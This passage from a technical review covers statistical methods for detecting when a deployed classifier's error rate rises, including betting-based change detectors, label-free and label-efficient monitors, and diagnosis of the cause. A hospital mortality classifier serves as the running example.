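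At a true error rate of 30%, the logarithm of the evidence rises by an average of 0.3 ln 2.8 + 0.7 ln 0.8 = 0.153 per case. It must reach ln 20, or about 3.0, to trigger an alarm, which takes about 20 labels. At an error rate of 10%, the logarithm falls by an average of 0.098 per case, and after 100 cases the evidence is typically below 0.0001.

A stake of 2 is a good choice only if the error rises a lot. Cao's formula for the growth lost by choosing the wrong stake implies that a stake of 2 works best for an error rate of 28%. The table shows roughly how many labels it takes to trigger an alarm at each error rate, with a stake of 2 and with the best stake for that rate.

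| True error rate | Labels with a stake of 2 | Best stake | Labels with the best stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Evidence shrinks | 0.11 | 5,500 |
| 16% | Evidence shrinks | 0.67 | 170 |
| 20% | 110 | 1.11 | 67 |
| 30% | 20 | 2.22 | 19 |

The hospital's new treatment raises the error to 16%, and a monitor with a stake of 2 would probably never detect the increase. The sicker patients raise the error to 11%, just over the limit. Even with the best stake, detecting this increase takes labels for about 5,500 patients, more than a year of admissions at 100 a week. No one knows the new error rate in advance, so Timans and colleagues adjust the stake as they go, raising it when recent errors are well above the limit. Cao instead divides the starting evidence among many stakes.

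### Restarting the test for late changes

The betting test is slow to detect a failure if the classifier has worked well for a long time. At an error rate of 8%, a stake of 2 typically shrinks the evidence by about 12% per patient. After 1,000 patients it is around 10⁻⁵³. If the error rate then jumps to 30%, the evidence has to climb back from that value, so an alarm takes about 820 labels instead of 20. Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay that grows in the same way with the time before the change.

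Two older methods avoid this by restarting the bet. CUSUM, from 1954, restarts it at 1 whenever the evidence has fallen below 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts method, from the 1960s, starts a new bet at every case and adds up all the bets. If G_t is the factor for case t, the two statistics are

CUSUM: U_t = G_t · max(1, U_{t−1})

Shiryaev–Roberts: V_t = G_t · (1 + V_{t−1})

and both start at 0. The table follows them through three correct predictions and three mistakes, again with factors of 0.8 and 2.8.

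| Prediction | Single bet | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correct | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| Correct | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1.95 |
| Mistake | 1.43 | 2.80 | 8.27 |
| Mistake | 4.01 | 7.84 | 25.94 |
| Mistake | 11.24 | 21.95 | 75.44 |

Restarting also creates more opportunities for a false alarm, so a threshold of 20 no longer limits the lifetime probability of one to 5%. It guarantees only that the average run length, the average number of cases before a false alarm, is at least 20, which is far too short. After t cases, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the sum of t bets. If the error stays within the limit, each bet is worth at most 1 on average, so the average sum is at most t. At the moment of an alarm, the average sum is also at most the average number of cases so far. An alarm at threshold A requires a sum of at least A, so the average run length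 must be at least A. The CUSUM statistic is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, so it has the same guarantee.

The original methods required a statistical model of the data before and after the change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extended them to any bounded quantity, such as a 0-or-1 loss, without assuming that the cases are independent. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, point out that such a threshold also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases to at most m/A. With A = 1,000, the chance is at most 9% over the first 90 cases. Monitors like Cao's, which nearly always raise an alarm at once, cannot meet this bound.

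Restarts can also keep the lifetime probability low if later bets start with less money. Saha and Ramdas weight the bet that starts at case s roughly in proportion to 1/(s(1 + ln s)²), scaled so that the weights add up to at most 1. The bet that starts after 1,000 patients gets about one hundred-thousandth of the total, and its winnings must offset that small start before it can set off an alarm. The extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, far more slowly than the delay of a single bet.

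The next table compares the options for a jump from 8% to 30% error after 1,000 patients, with a stake of 2 throughout.

| Method | Threshold | Guarantee | Labels after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bet | 20 | Lifetime probability at most 5% | 820 |
| Weighted restarts | 20 | Lifetime probability at most 5% | 95 |
| CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts | 1,000 | Average run length at least 1,000 cases | 45 |

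Smaller rises still take much longer. With the best stake and a threshold of 1,000, CUSUM needs about 400 labels to detect the new treatment. Collecting them takes four weeks of admissions, plus two weeks for the last outcomes to arrive.

All these tests need a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable error rates. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) lists this requirement as a restriction on the methods of Shin and colleagues. Saha and Ramdas remove the requirement by testing whether the data fit any single unchanging distribution. Applied to a classifier's errors, their method could catch a change, but it would also raise an alarm if the classifier improved.

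### Monitoring with true labels

The betting examples treat the 10% limit as known. But the hospital measured its 8% reference error on only 1,000 patients, and the true figure could be a little higher or lower. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this uncertainty. They compute an upper confidence bound on the reference risk and a lower confidence bound on the running risk, the average since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when

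lower bound on running risk > upper bound on reference risk + tolerance.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct with a chosen probability, however often the operator checks them. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of failing, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent cases, but it holds for any kind of shift, even when labels arrive late or in batches.

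Using an upper bound on the reference error and a lower bound on the running risk delays the alarm. In one simulation with 1,000 reference cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured error. If the same were true for the hospital, the running risk would have to pass 12.5% instead of 10%. If the error doubles from 8% to 16% after 1,000 patients, the running risk takes about another 1,290 patients to reach 12.5%, compared with 334 to reach 10%, and its lower bound takes longer still. A bigger reference set or restarting the test would shorten the delay.

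Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one way to restart the test: begin a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of them does. If each test has a lifetime false-alarm probability of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ. A δ of 5% therefore guarantees an average of only 20 cases, and guaranteeing 1,000 requires a δ of 0.1%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection method to the same problem, and its expected delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

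The method measures mistakes directly, so it can distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones even when people would misjudge them. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits, set a tolerance of ten points, and tested it on distorted versions. Only one of these distortions, moving the digits within the frame, was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks the mildest to a person.

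### Replacing the labels with estimated errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues adapt this method for operators who have no current labels. They train a second model to predict the size of the classifier's error on each case. They then use labelled reference data to choose a cutoff, flag cases whose predicted error exceeds it as probable mistakes, and monitor the share of flagged cases.

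Suppose the second model flags 100 of the hospital's 1,000 reference patients. The classifier is wrong about 60 of them and right about 40, and it is wrong about 20 unflagged patients. In a later month, the second model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Subtracting the 40 correct predictions expected among them leaves at least 160 mistakes, so the error rate is at least 16%. The monitor then subtracts a margin for sampling error and raises an alarm if the result is still too high.

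The calculation assumes that flagged but correct predictions are no more common now than in the reference data. If the classifier is right about all 100 extra flagged patients, its error is still 8%, but the calculation gives 16% and can set off a false alarm. Under this assumption, Amoukou and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. They do not claim it always holds exactly, but they report only small violations in realistic settings.

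The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. After the hospital adopts the new treatment, the second model still flags 100 patients, so the calculation gives a lower bound of 60 mistakes, but there are actually 160.

The second model does not have to be accurate. In tests on four tabular data sets, the second models explained less than 30% of the variation in the error (R² below 0.3), but their flags still caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. Separate results below show how often the whole monitor raised a correct alarm, alongside results for a simpler version that treats predicted errors as true errors.

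| Test | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts | Flagged cases | 83% | 11% |
| | Predicted errors used directly | 67% | 41% |
| Census records from other states and years | Flagged cases | 48% | 2% |
| | Predicted errors used directly | 1% | 19% |

The test on artificial shifts included more than 7,000 of them and counted a shift as harmful if the same method would have raised an alarm with true labels. The 83% therefore measures how well estimated errors can replace true labels, and it excludes harmful shifts that the method would have missed even with labels. The census test compared actual error rates with a tolerance of zero, so many of the missed shifts may have been small.

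In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to classifiers that keep adapting to unlabelled data while in use. They drop the second model and flag cases on which the classifier has low confidence. They choose a new cutoff using the labelled reference data each time the classifier changes, because adapting can make it more confident without making it more accurate.

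Their weaker assumption allows flagged but correct predictions to become more common, as long as the increase is no larger than the number of unflagged mistakes. Suppose the hospital's monitor flags 200 patients and the classifier is right about 70 of them instead of the expected 40. The calculation still subtracts 40 from 200 and gives at least 160 mistakes. Only 130 of the flagged predictions are mistakes, so the result is correct if the classifier made at least 30 mistakes among the other patients.

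On photographs with increasing amounts of noise, the lower bound computed without labels stayed close to the one computed with them. In the same test, the assumption of Amoukou and colleagues failed when the loss was the ordinary error rate. The new monitor also detected a classifier whose adjustments had led it to put every image in the same class.

The weaker assumption mostly held for classifiers that adjust themselves, but for a classifier that does not change, it failed throughout the test with the heaviest noise. The noise was harmful, so an alarm would have been correct, but the false-alarm guarantee no longer applied. An operator can check the assumption only with labels from current use. Schirmer and colleagues set a loose limit of 20% on the lifetime probability, and suggest that controlling the average run length instead might give faster alarms.

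### Correcting the estimates with a few labels

A small number of true labels can remove the need for such an assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a labelling model, which can be a language model or the monitored classifier itself, to produce synthetic labels for many cases. They then use a few true labels to measure how wrong the synthetic ones are. In its simplest form, the estimate is

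estimated risk = average loss on unlabelled cases, by synthetic labels
+ average of (loss by true label − loss by synthetic label) on labelled cases.

Suppose the synthetic labels imply that the classifier is wrong on 5% of 1,500 cases that have no true labels. On another 100 cases with both kinds of label, it is wrong on 16 by the true labels and 6 by the synthetic ones. Adding this ten-point difference to the 5% gives an estimated error rate of 15%.

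The labelling model's errors cancel out on average, provided the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas and keep the rule's lifetime guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the synthetic labels are poor, though poor labels make the estimate noisier and delay the alarm. The method can also multiply both synthetic terms by a weight learned from past cases, so it relies less on a poor labelling model.

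In the experiments, one true label arrived at each time step along with 15 unlabelled cases. One test used photographs with gradually increasing noise. The other gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 onwards.

| Test | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm with corrected synthetic labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
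| Language model | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The unlabelled cases shortened the delay from 200 steps to 160 in one test and from 250 to 220 in the other, a modest gain for 15 times as many inputs. The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the photograph test. In the language-model test, better labelling models led to earlier alarms, with the average at about step 509 for the weakest model and step 450 for the strongest. These figures are for a lifetime false-alarm limit of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

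All four methods in the next table aim to control the lifetime false-alarm probability. The last column applies them to the hospital's new treatment.

| Method | Current labels | Assumption about the estimated errors | New treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Every monitored case | None | Detectable |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few | None | Detectable from the true labels |
| Schirmer and colleagues | None | Any rise in false flags is matched by mistakes without a flag | Not detectable |
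| Amoukou and colleagues | None | No rise in false flags | Not detectable |

### Choosing the window

Averaging the error over a recent window instead of the whole deployment makes the average react faster to a late change, but it also varies more because it covers fewer cases. Suppose the hospital raised an alarm whenever more than 10% of the predictions in its window were wrong. The table shows the chance of being above that threshold at any one time while the true error rate is 8%, and how many patients it takes for the expected error in the window to reach 10% after the true rate doubles to 16%.

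| Window | Chance of exceeding 10% at a true error of 8% | Patients needed after the error doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 50 patients | 21% | 13 |
| 200 patients | 12% | 50 |
| 1,000 patients | 1% | 250 |

Timans and colleagues measured the same trade-off. They used the uncertainty of a network trained on photographs of objects to recognise outliers, which were pictures of house numbers. The share of outliers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The team monitored many versions of the detector, each with a different cutoff and an error limit of 10%. They compared the betting test with a simple rule that raises an alarm as soon as the average error in the window passes the limit. The table shows results for one labelled case per step. The false-alarm column shows the share of versions for which the simple rule raised a false alarm in more than 10% of runs.

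| Window | Delay, simple rule | Versions with too many false alarms, simple rule | Delay, betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| 200 | 180 | 4% | 355 |
| 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| 10 | 37 | 73% | 394 |

The betting test raised no false alarms in this experiment at any window length. However, the proof for a single bet covers one that keeps all its past evidence, and does not automatically extend to a bet that discards old cases. Shortening the window from 200 steps to 50 hardly reduced the test's delay, and shortening it further to ten increased the delay, probably because ten steps provide too few cases to choose the stake well.

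Labelling more cases per step eases the trade-off between false alarms and delay. With a 50-step window, going from one labelled case per step to ten cut the share of versions with too many false alarms under the simple rule from 71% to 4%. The betting test's delay fell from 349 steps to 176, although the test used more labels in total.

Shin and colleagues point out that the best window also depends on the size of the change, which the operator does not know in advance. Instead of using a window, they run several restarted bets with different stakes and raise an alarm when the average of the bets' statistics reaches the threshold. This average has the same run-length guarantee as each bet alone, so the operator can prepare for both large and small changes without weakening that guarantee.

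## Using unlabelled signals to decide when to pay for labels

An operator with a small label budget can spread the labels evenly over time or save them for periods when something seems to have changed. Saving them requires a signal that doesn't need labels, such as the share of high blood results or the classifier's average confidence. Under a rule called confirmation, a change in this signal may start labelling, but only the labels may justify an alarm. In the example of the broken laboratory link, the fall in high results would prompt staff to check recent predictions, but the alarm would go off only if too many were wrong.

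If labels must confirm the signal before the monitor raises an alarm, a benign shift like the one in Cao's census data from Washington, DC uses some labels but need not cause a false alarm. But the monitor can miss a harmful change at either step. If the signal reacts to 80% of harmful changes and the labels confirm 90% of those, the monitor detects 72%.

### Requesting labels after a suspected change

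MD3, an early method from *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), tracks the margin density, which is the share of recent cases close to the classifier's decision boundary. If this share moves too many standard deviations from its reference value, MD3 requests labels for the next batch of cases. It retrains the classifier only if accuracy on that batch has fallen by more than the same number of standard deviations.

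The table shows how the margin density responded to four artificial shifts. The last column measures the change in the inputs on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Shift | Rise in error | Change in margin density | Change in inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input moves across the boundary | 19 points | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Cases move away from the boundary | None | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Cases move towards the boundary | 5 points | 0.42 | 0.58 |
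| All inputs change drastically | 50 points | −0.05 | 0.69 |

The margin density distinguishes the two middle shifts, which look equally large in the inputs. But it hardly changes in the worst failure, because the new mistakes are far from the boundary, where the classifier is confident. MD3 would therefore never request the labels that could reveal them. The paper describes such drastic changes as rare.

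*Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) uses a stricter second step. The better of its two versions tracks the distance between the classifier's probabilities and its predicted label. With two classes, this distance is 0.14 at 90% confidence and 0.57 at 60%. When the average distance rises significantly, the method requests labels for N cases before the suspected change and N after, where N is the size of the original training set.

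The method then trains one classifier on the older cases and tests it on the newer ones, and trains another on the newer cases and tests it on the older ones. It compares their errors with those from random splits of the same cases. If nothing has changed, the order of the cases should not matter, and the errors should be similar. If the errors clearly differ, the method retrains the deployed classifier on the newer cases. Otherwise it goes back to tracking the unlabelled signal.

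Yu and colleagues tested this version on three real data streams. USENET1 consists of newsgroup messages for a reader whose interests change. The task in Keystroke is to identify people by their typing, and the task in Posture is to recognise body positions.

| Stream | Labels used | Drifts found | Accuracy | Accuracy without updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENET1 | 31% | 100% | 85% | 57% |
| Keystroke | 14% | 14% | 88% | 56% |
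| Posture | 15% | 100% | 56% | 46% |

On USENET1, the 2004 stream detector described earlier found only 75% of the drifts, although it used every label. The Keystroke result shows that the number of drifts found is a poor measure of how much a method helps, because the method found only one in seven but accuracy was still 32 points higher than without updates.

The other version compares the distribution of each input separately before requesting labels, and it found no drift on USENET1. Neither version requested any labels on 4CR, an artificial stream in which the labels change but the overall distribution of the inputs does not. Detectors that used every label worked well on that stream.

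### Keeping some routine labels

*MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) protects against this failure by using the signal to adjust the labelling rate without ever stopping labelling. The method usually compares recent confidence scores with slightly older ones and ranks the difference among all earlier differences. The more unusual the difference, the shorter the interval between labels. The label budget determines the shortest interval, and the error the operator will tolerate in the accuracy estimate determines the longest.

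Suppose the hospital estimates accuracy from its last 500 labels, wants the estimate to be within ten points of the true accuracy, and assumes that accuracy changes by at most one point per 1,000 patients. MLDemon's formula allows about 5.5 points for sampling error, which leaves 4.5 for changes since the labels were collected. If the hospital labels every 18th patient, the 500 labels cover 9,000 patients and are on average 4,500 patients old, so changes in accuracy could account for the full 4.5 points. The hospital can therefore wait at most 18 patients between labels.

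Ginart and colleagues tested MLDemon on eight data streams, using three measures of how wrong the monitor was about the classifier's accuracy. In 19 of the 24 comparisons, MLDemon had a better overall trade-off between labels and monitoring error than either request-and-reverify or labelling on a fixed schedule. On average, request-and-reverify scored 62% worse than the best method, but it sometimes beat MLDemon when the confidence signal was very informative, because it did not request routine labels.

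They also prove that request-and-reverify has no useful worst-case guarantee, whatever signal it uses. If the labelling rule changes slowly while the inputs stay the same, the signal never prompts a request, and the last accuracy estimate becomes increasingly wrong. MLDemon's worst-case loss, which combines label costs and estimation error, shrinks as the drift slows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, drift 16 times slower halves this loss. A fixed schedule has the same worst-case guarantee, so MLDemon's advantage depends on the signal being informative at least sometimes.

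The method assumes that an expert provides each label almost immediately. That is realistic for a moderator reviewing a social media post, but not for a hospital that has to wait 14 days for an outcome.

### Why a label-only monitor has to wait

Cao studies how much sooner a monitor can detect a change by using the unlabelled inputs. The monitor sees every input and can request the label of any case. Its label rate b is the average share of cases it may label while the data still resemble the reference data. After a change, there is no limit. The alarm is a restarted betting test that updates its evidence only when a label arrives.

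Cao's monitors decide whether to label each case before receiving its input. If the hospital labelled only patients with high blood results, it would find 20% of the predictions wrong instead of 8% and could raise a false alarm. Deciding in advance avoids this bias, so the false-alarm guarantee holds whatever triggers the labelling.

Suppose the monitor uses only its past labels to decide when to request the next one. With b = 1%, it might label every 100th case. If the classifier fails just after a label, the monitor gets no evidence of the failure from the next 99 cases. A different schedule does not help, because no new information arrives between labels that could trigger an earlier request. Labelling more often at one time also means labelling less often at another, so the average gap is still about 100 cases.

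Cao proves that the delay, counted from the least favourable moment for the change, is at least about

ln A / h(r) + 1/b,

where A is the alarm threshold and r is the new error rate. If τ is the highest acceptable error rate, then

h(r) = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

is the evidence that each label adds on average with the best stake. The first term is the time needed to gather enough evidence when every case has a label. The second is the wait for the first label after the change.

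For the hospital's new treatment and a threshold of 1,000, the first term is about 400 patients, the same as the earlier figure for CUSUM. The wait adds 100 patients at a label rate of 1% and 500 at 0.2%. The proof applies to very low label rates and high thresholds, so these figures are only a guide.

The proof also requires a limit on early false alarms, because a target for the average run length would not rule out the monitor described earlier, which raises an alarm at once in 99% of deployments. That monitor could label every case in the other 1%, meeting the label budget on average without ever waiting for a label.

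### How an input trigger removes the wait

Cao's input trigger divides the cases into blocks and compares each block's average inputs with the reference average. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the monitor labels every case in the next block. Cao sets the threshold so that a share b of reference blocks exceeds it by chance, which keeps the label rate on reference data at b. If a harmful change also moves the inputs far enough, labelling starts within about two blocks. For a simple model with normally distributed inputs, Cao proves that the delay is then about ln A / h(r), without the extra 1/b.

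Cao tested the trigger on the income classifier and on a second classifier, trained on Californian records from the same American Community Survey (ACS) to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. In each run, the monitor received 5,000 cases from California and then up to 200,000 from another state. Cao used three harmful states for each task and did 500 runs for each combination of state and label rate.

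The table shows the average delay, in cases, for the commute classifier in Nebraska, where its error rose from 30.9% to 43.7%, above the limit of 34.4%. Runs without an alarm count as a delay of 200,000 cases.

| Method | Label rate 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling every case | 803 | 803 | 803 |
| Input trigger | 838 | 847 | 858 |
| Best label-only rule | 3,715 | 6,420 | 16,682 |
| Random sampling | 77,356 | 142,961 | 193,592 |

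Across both tasks and all six states, the best label-only rule took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input trigger. A hospital with 100 admissions a week would take about two months to see 858 cases and more than three years to see 16,682.

The unavoidable wait accounts for little of that difference. At a label rate of 0.2%, it is 500 cases, but the label-only rule was almost 16,000 cases slower than labelling everything. This rule labels consecutive cases and keeps a score that rises with each mistake and falls with each correct prediction. When the score drops below zero, the rule stops labelling for a while. On Californian data, it labelled about six cases at a time and then paused for 2,904. Six labels are often too few to reveal a rise in error from 31% to 44%, so the rule could pause several more times after the change.

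Cao leaves open whether a better label-only rule could match the theoretical minimum. In Nebraska, a rule that did so would take only about 1.5 times as long as the trigger. However, Cao made the trigger's advantage look smaller by giving the label-only rules the exact Californian error rate and reporting the best of three designs after seeing the results. The inputs had clearly changed in all six states, so the tests do not show how often a harmful change would set off the trigger in practice.

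### When errors rise but the inputs stay the same

To simulate a failure undetectable from the inputs, Cao kept using Californian cases but randomly switched some predictions between right and wrong. The income classifier's error rose from 17.1% to 27.0%, and the commute classifier's from 30.9% to 39.4%. The table shows how many of the 500 runs ended without an alarm after 200,000 cases.

| Label rate | Income, input trigger | Income, label-only rule | Commute, input trigger | Commute, label-only rule |
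|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 153 | 0 | 411 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 316 | 0 | 493 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 458 | 0 | 500 | 2 |

When the inputs don't change, the trigger starts labelling only by chance. At a label rate of 0.2%, this yields about 400 labels over 200,000 cases. But detecting the commute classifier's failure at Cao's threshold of one million takes about 2,500 labels, even with the best stake.

The hospital's new treatment causes this kind of failure, and a more sensitive trigger would not help. Cao proves that when the inputs stay the same, the wait is about 1/b for every monitor, including those that use the inputs.

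### When the inputs change but accuracy does not fall

A benign shift causes the opposite problem. The income classifier was more accurate in DC than in California, and the commute classifier was more accurate in Alaska. The trigger kept requesting labels anyway because it compared every block with the California data. The table shows how many labels it requested over 200,000 cases. The last column is for a modified trigger that can update its reference data.

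| Label rate | Labels expected at that rate | Labels requested in Alaska | Share requested in DC | Share in DC, modified trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 199,968 | 99.87% | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 199,960 | 99.85% | 1.9% |
| 0.2% | 400 | 199,952 | 99.79% | 1.8% |

None of the runs in Alaska raised a false alarm, so confirmation prevented alarms over a harmless change. But a hospital that planned to check one patient's record a week would suddenly have to check all 100.

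The modified trigger runs a second betting test, which gathers evidence that the error is below the limit. Once that evidence is strong enough, the current inputs become the new reference and the labelling rate falls again. In DC, this version raised no false alarms, and in the other states it detected the harmful shifts just as quickly. However, it needs at least 2,700 to 3,200 labels to update the reference, and Cao tested it on only one benign shift. If the classifier deteriorates during the second test, its earlier good results could also lead the monitor to accept the new data as safe.

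### The hybrid rule and its price

Cao's hybrid rule gives half the label rate to the input trigger and half to a label-only rule. It requests a label whenever either one would, and every label counts towards the same alarm. In the six harmful states, its average delay was between 0.5% shorter and 2.4% longer than the input trigger's.

When the inputs stay the same, the hybrid does worse than the label-only rule because its label-only part gets half the label rate and has to wait about twice as long. On the income task, the hybrid took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long as the corresponding label-only rule with the full rate. On the commute task at a label rate of 0.2%, the hybrid missed 49 of 500 runs, while the label-only rule missed 2 and the trigger missed all 500.

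This makes the hybrid a better default than the trigger alone, unless the operator has good reason to expect every harmful change to shift the inputs. The hybrid does not solve the problem of benign shifts, since in Alaska it also requested labels for about 99.98% of cases. An operator with a fixed budget would need to add a cap on labels, because Cao's rules have none. A cap below about 400 labels would usually stop the hospital's monitor before it could confirm a rise in error to 16%. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) likewise combines unlabelled signals with a few random labels under a budget, and also uses them to choose a response.

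The hybrid could also miss small rises in error. In the income task, Cao had rounded the label-only rule's score, so the score tended to fall unless the error was above 21.9%, even though the limit was 20.1%. At an error of 21%, with unchanged inputs and a label rate of 0.5%, the hybrid missed the rise in 483 of 500 runs, even after a million cases. A redesigned version with more accurate rounding missed none, but took an average of 146,702 cases to detect the rise.

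### Choosing which cases to label

Once labelling starts, the operator can also choose cases that are more informative than a random sample. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines two standard ways of doing this.

Importance sampling selects likely mistakes more often, then weights the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection. Suppose a spam filter has high confidence on 900 of 1,000 messages and misclassifies 9 of them, and has low confidence on the other 100 and misclassifies 30. Its error rate is 3.9%, so a random sample of 100 messages contains about four mistakes on average. If the operator takes half the sample from the low-confidence messages, the sample contains about 15.5 mistakes on average, 15 of them from that group. Each high-confidence message then counts 1.8 times and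 each low-confidence one 0.2 times, which gives (0.5 × 1.8 + 15 × 0.2)/100 = 3.9%. The estimate is correct on average, and a random sample would need about 180 labels to be equally precise.

Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups, such as the predicted classes, and gives each group a share of the labels that matches its size. This removes the chance variation in how many labels each group receives. The combined method, stratified importance sampling, draws likely mistakes more often within each group:

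estimated error = Σ_j w_j · (1/n_j) Σ z(x) p_j(x)/q_j(x).

Here w_j is group j's share of all cases and n_j is its number of labels. For each labelled case x, z(x) is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 otherwise, p_j(x) is the chance of drawing x at random from its group, and q_j(x) is the chance of being drawn that the operator gave it.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro compared the methods on six data sets. The table covers four of them and shows the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of each method. A value of 9 means that random sampling would need about nine times as many labels to reach the same error.

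| Data | Classifier's error | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Proprietary records | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The largest gains came on data sets where mistakes were rare. Importance sampling alone beat the combined method with 2,500 labels on the proprietary records, scoring 4.86 against 4.53. On MNIST, a method that updated its sampling after each batch of labels scored 10.31 with 100 labels, but it requires several rounds of labelling. The published table shows selected combinations of groups and sampling rules, and an operator would have to choose a combination before seeing many labels.

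These tests used fixed data sets, and a shift can reverse importance sampling's advantage. Suppose spammers find a disguise that raises the number of mistakes among the spam filter's 900 confident messages from 9 to 90. The importance-sampling estimate is still correct on average but is now less precise than one from a random sample of the same size, because most of the mistakes are in the group that the operator samples less often, and each sampled mistake counts 1.8 times.

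Unequal sampling can also delay an alarm. In the income tests at a label rate of 0.5%, Cao tried a rule that labelled likely mistakes more often and other cases with a probability as low as 0.05%. A label from one of these other cases can have a weight of 2,000, so the betting test has to use tiny stakes to keep its evidence from becoming negative. In each of the three harmful states, the rule missed the harm in all 500 runs, while random sampling with a similar correction missed it in between 102 and 424. Cao also attributes the poor result to the model used to predict mistakes, which underestimated the error in the new states.

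If a change affects only some kinds of case, a random sample may contain few of them. For example, if only one ward adopts the hospital's new treatment and that ward has 5% of the patients, a random check of 100 predictions would include about five from it. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, divide the label budget between regions of the input space where the model has recently made large errors and regions they have not checked for a long time. They developed and tested the method for models that predict numbers, such as electricity prices, but say it extends to classifiers. The method raises an alarm when errors among the chosen cases are unusually large or variable, which can happen even if the model's overall risk is still within tolerance.

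## Diagnosing the cause of an accuracy drop

Once labels confirm an alarm, the operator knows that accuracy has fallen but often doesn't know why. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes that drift tests often reveal little about the cause, and that poorly explained alerts add to alert fatigue. Diagnosis means finding out whether the inputs or their relation to the labels changed, how much of the drop each change explains, and which features or groups of cases are involved.

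With only one yes-or-no input, the hospital can find the kind of change by counting deaths.

| Situation | High results on record | Deaths after a high result | Deaths after a normal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| Sicker patients | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| New treatment | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| Deaths double | 35% | 91% | 12% |
| Half of high results recorded as normal | 10% | 80% | 13% |

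The hospital can recognise the new treatment from the 200 labelled patients in the confirmation step. About 40 of them have a high result, and about 16 of those die, compared with an expected 32. This kind of counting is impractical for a classifier with 91 inputs because there are far too many combinations.

### Comparing two monitors

One way to find the cause is to monitor different parts of the system separately and see which monitors raise an alarm. In Hindy and colleagues' aircraft example, a degraded camera changes the images but not the distribution of the plane's estimated distance from the centre of the runway, while a new airport changes both. Each monitor uses a small network to predict whether two samples come from the same distribution. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than chance. Each correct prediction multiplies the evidence of a change by 1.46, and each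 wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 100, which takes at least 13 correct predictions.

In 100 simulated trials, the alarm came after an average of 15 samples for a noisy camera and 22 for a new airport, compared with 38 and 63 for an older method. Every diagnosis was correct. The monitors need no labels, but the designer must know in advance which signals each cause affects. A camera noisy enough to distort the position estimates would be misdiagnosed as a new airport.

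*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses labels in one of its two monitors, so it can also identify concept shift.

1. When a label arrives, compute an error score, such as the difference between the predicted and the actual value.
2. Compute the share of reference scores that are at least as large. This is the case's p-value. If nothing has changed, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.
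3. Bet that the p-values will be unusually small or unusually large. A bet on small values multiplies the evidence by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.03 multiplies it by 1.47 and one of 0.90 by 0.60.
4. Raise an alarm when the evidence reaches 100, for a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 1%.

The other monitor runs the same kind of test on the distance from each new input to its nearest neighbours, so it needs no labels. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts weighting the reference cases by their estimated density ratio, as in importance weighting. If the shift is mild, the weighted reference scores match the new ones, and the evidence stops growing.

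| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Benign covariate shift |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct by weighting |

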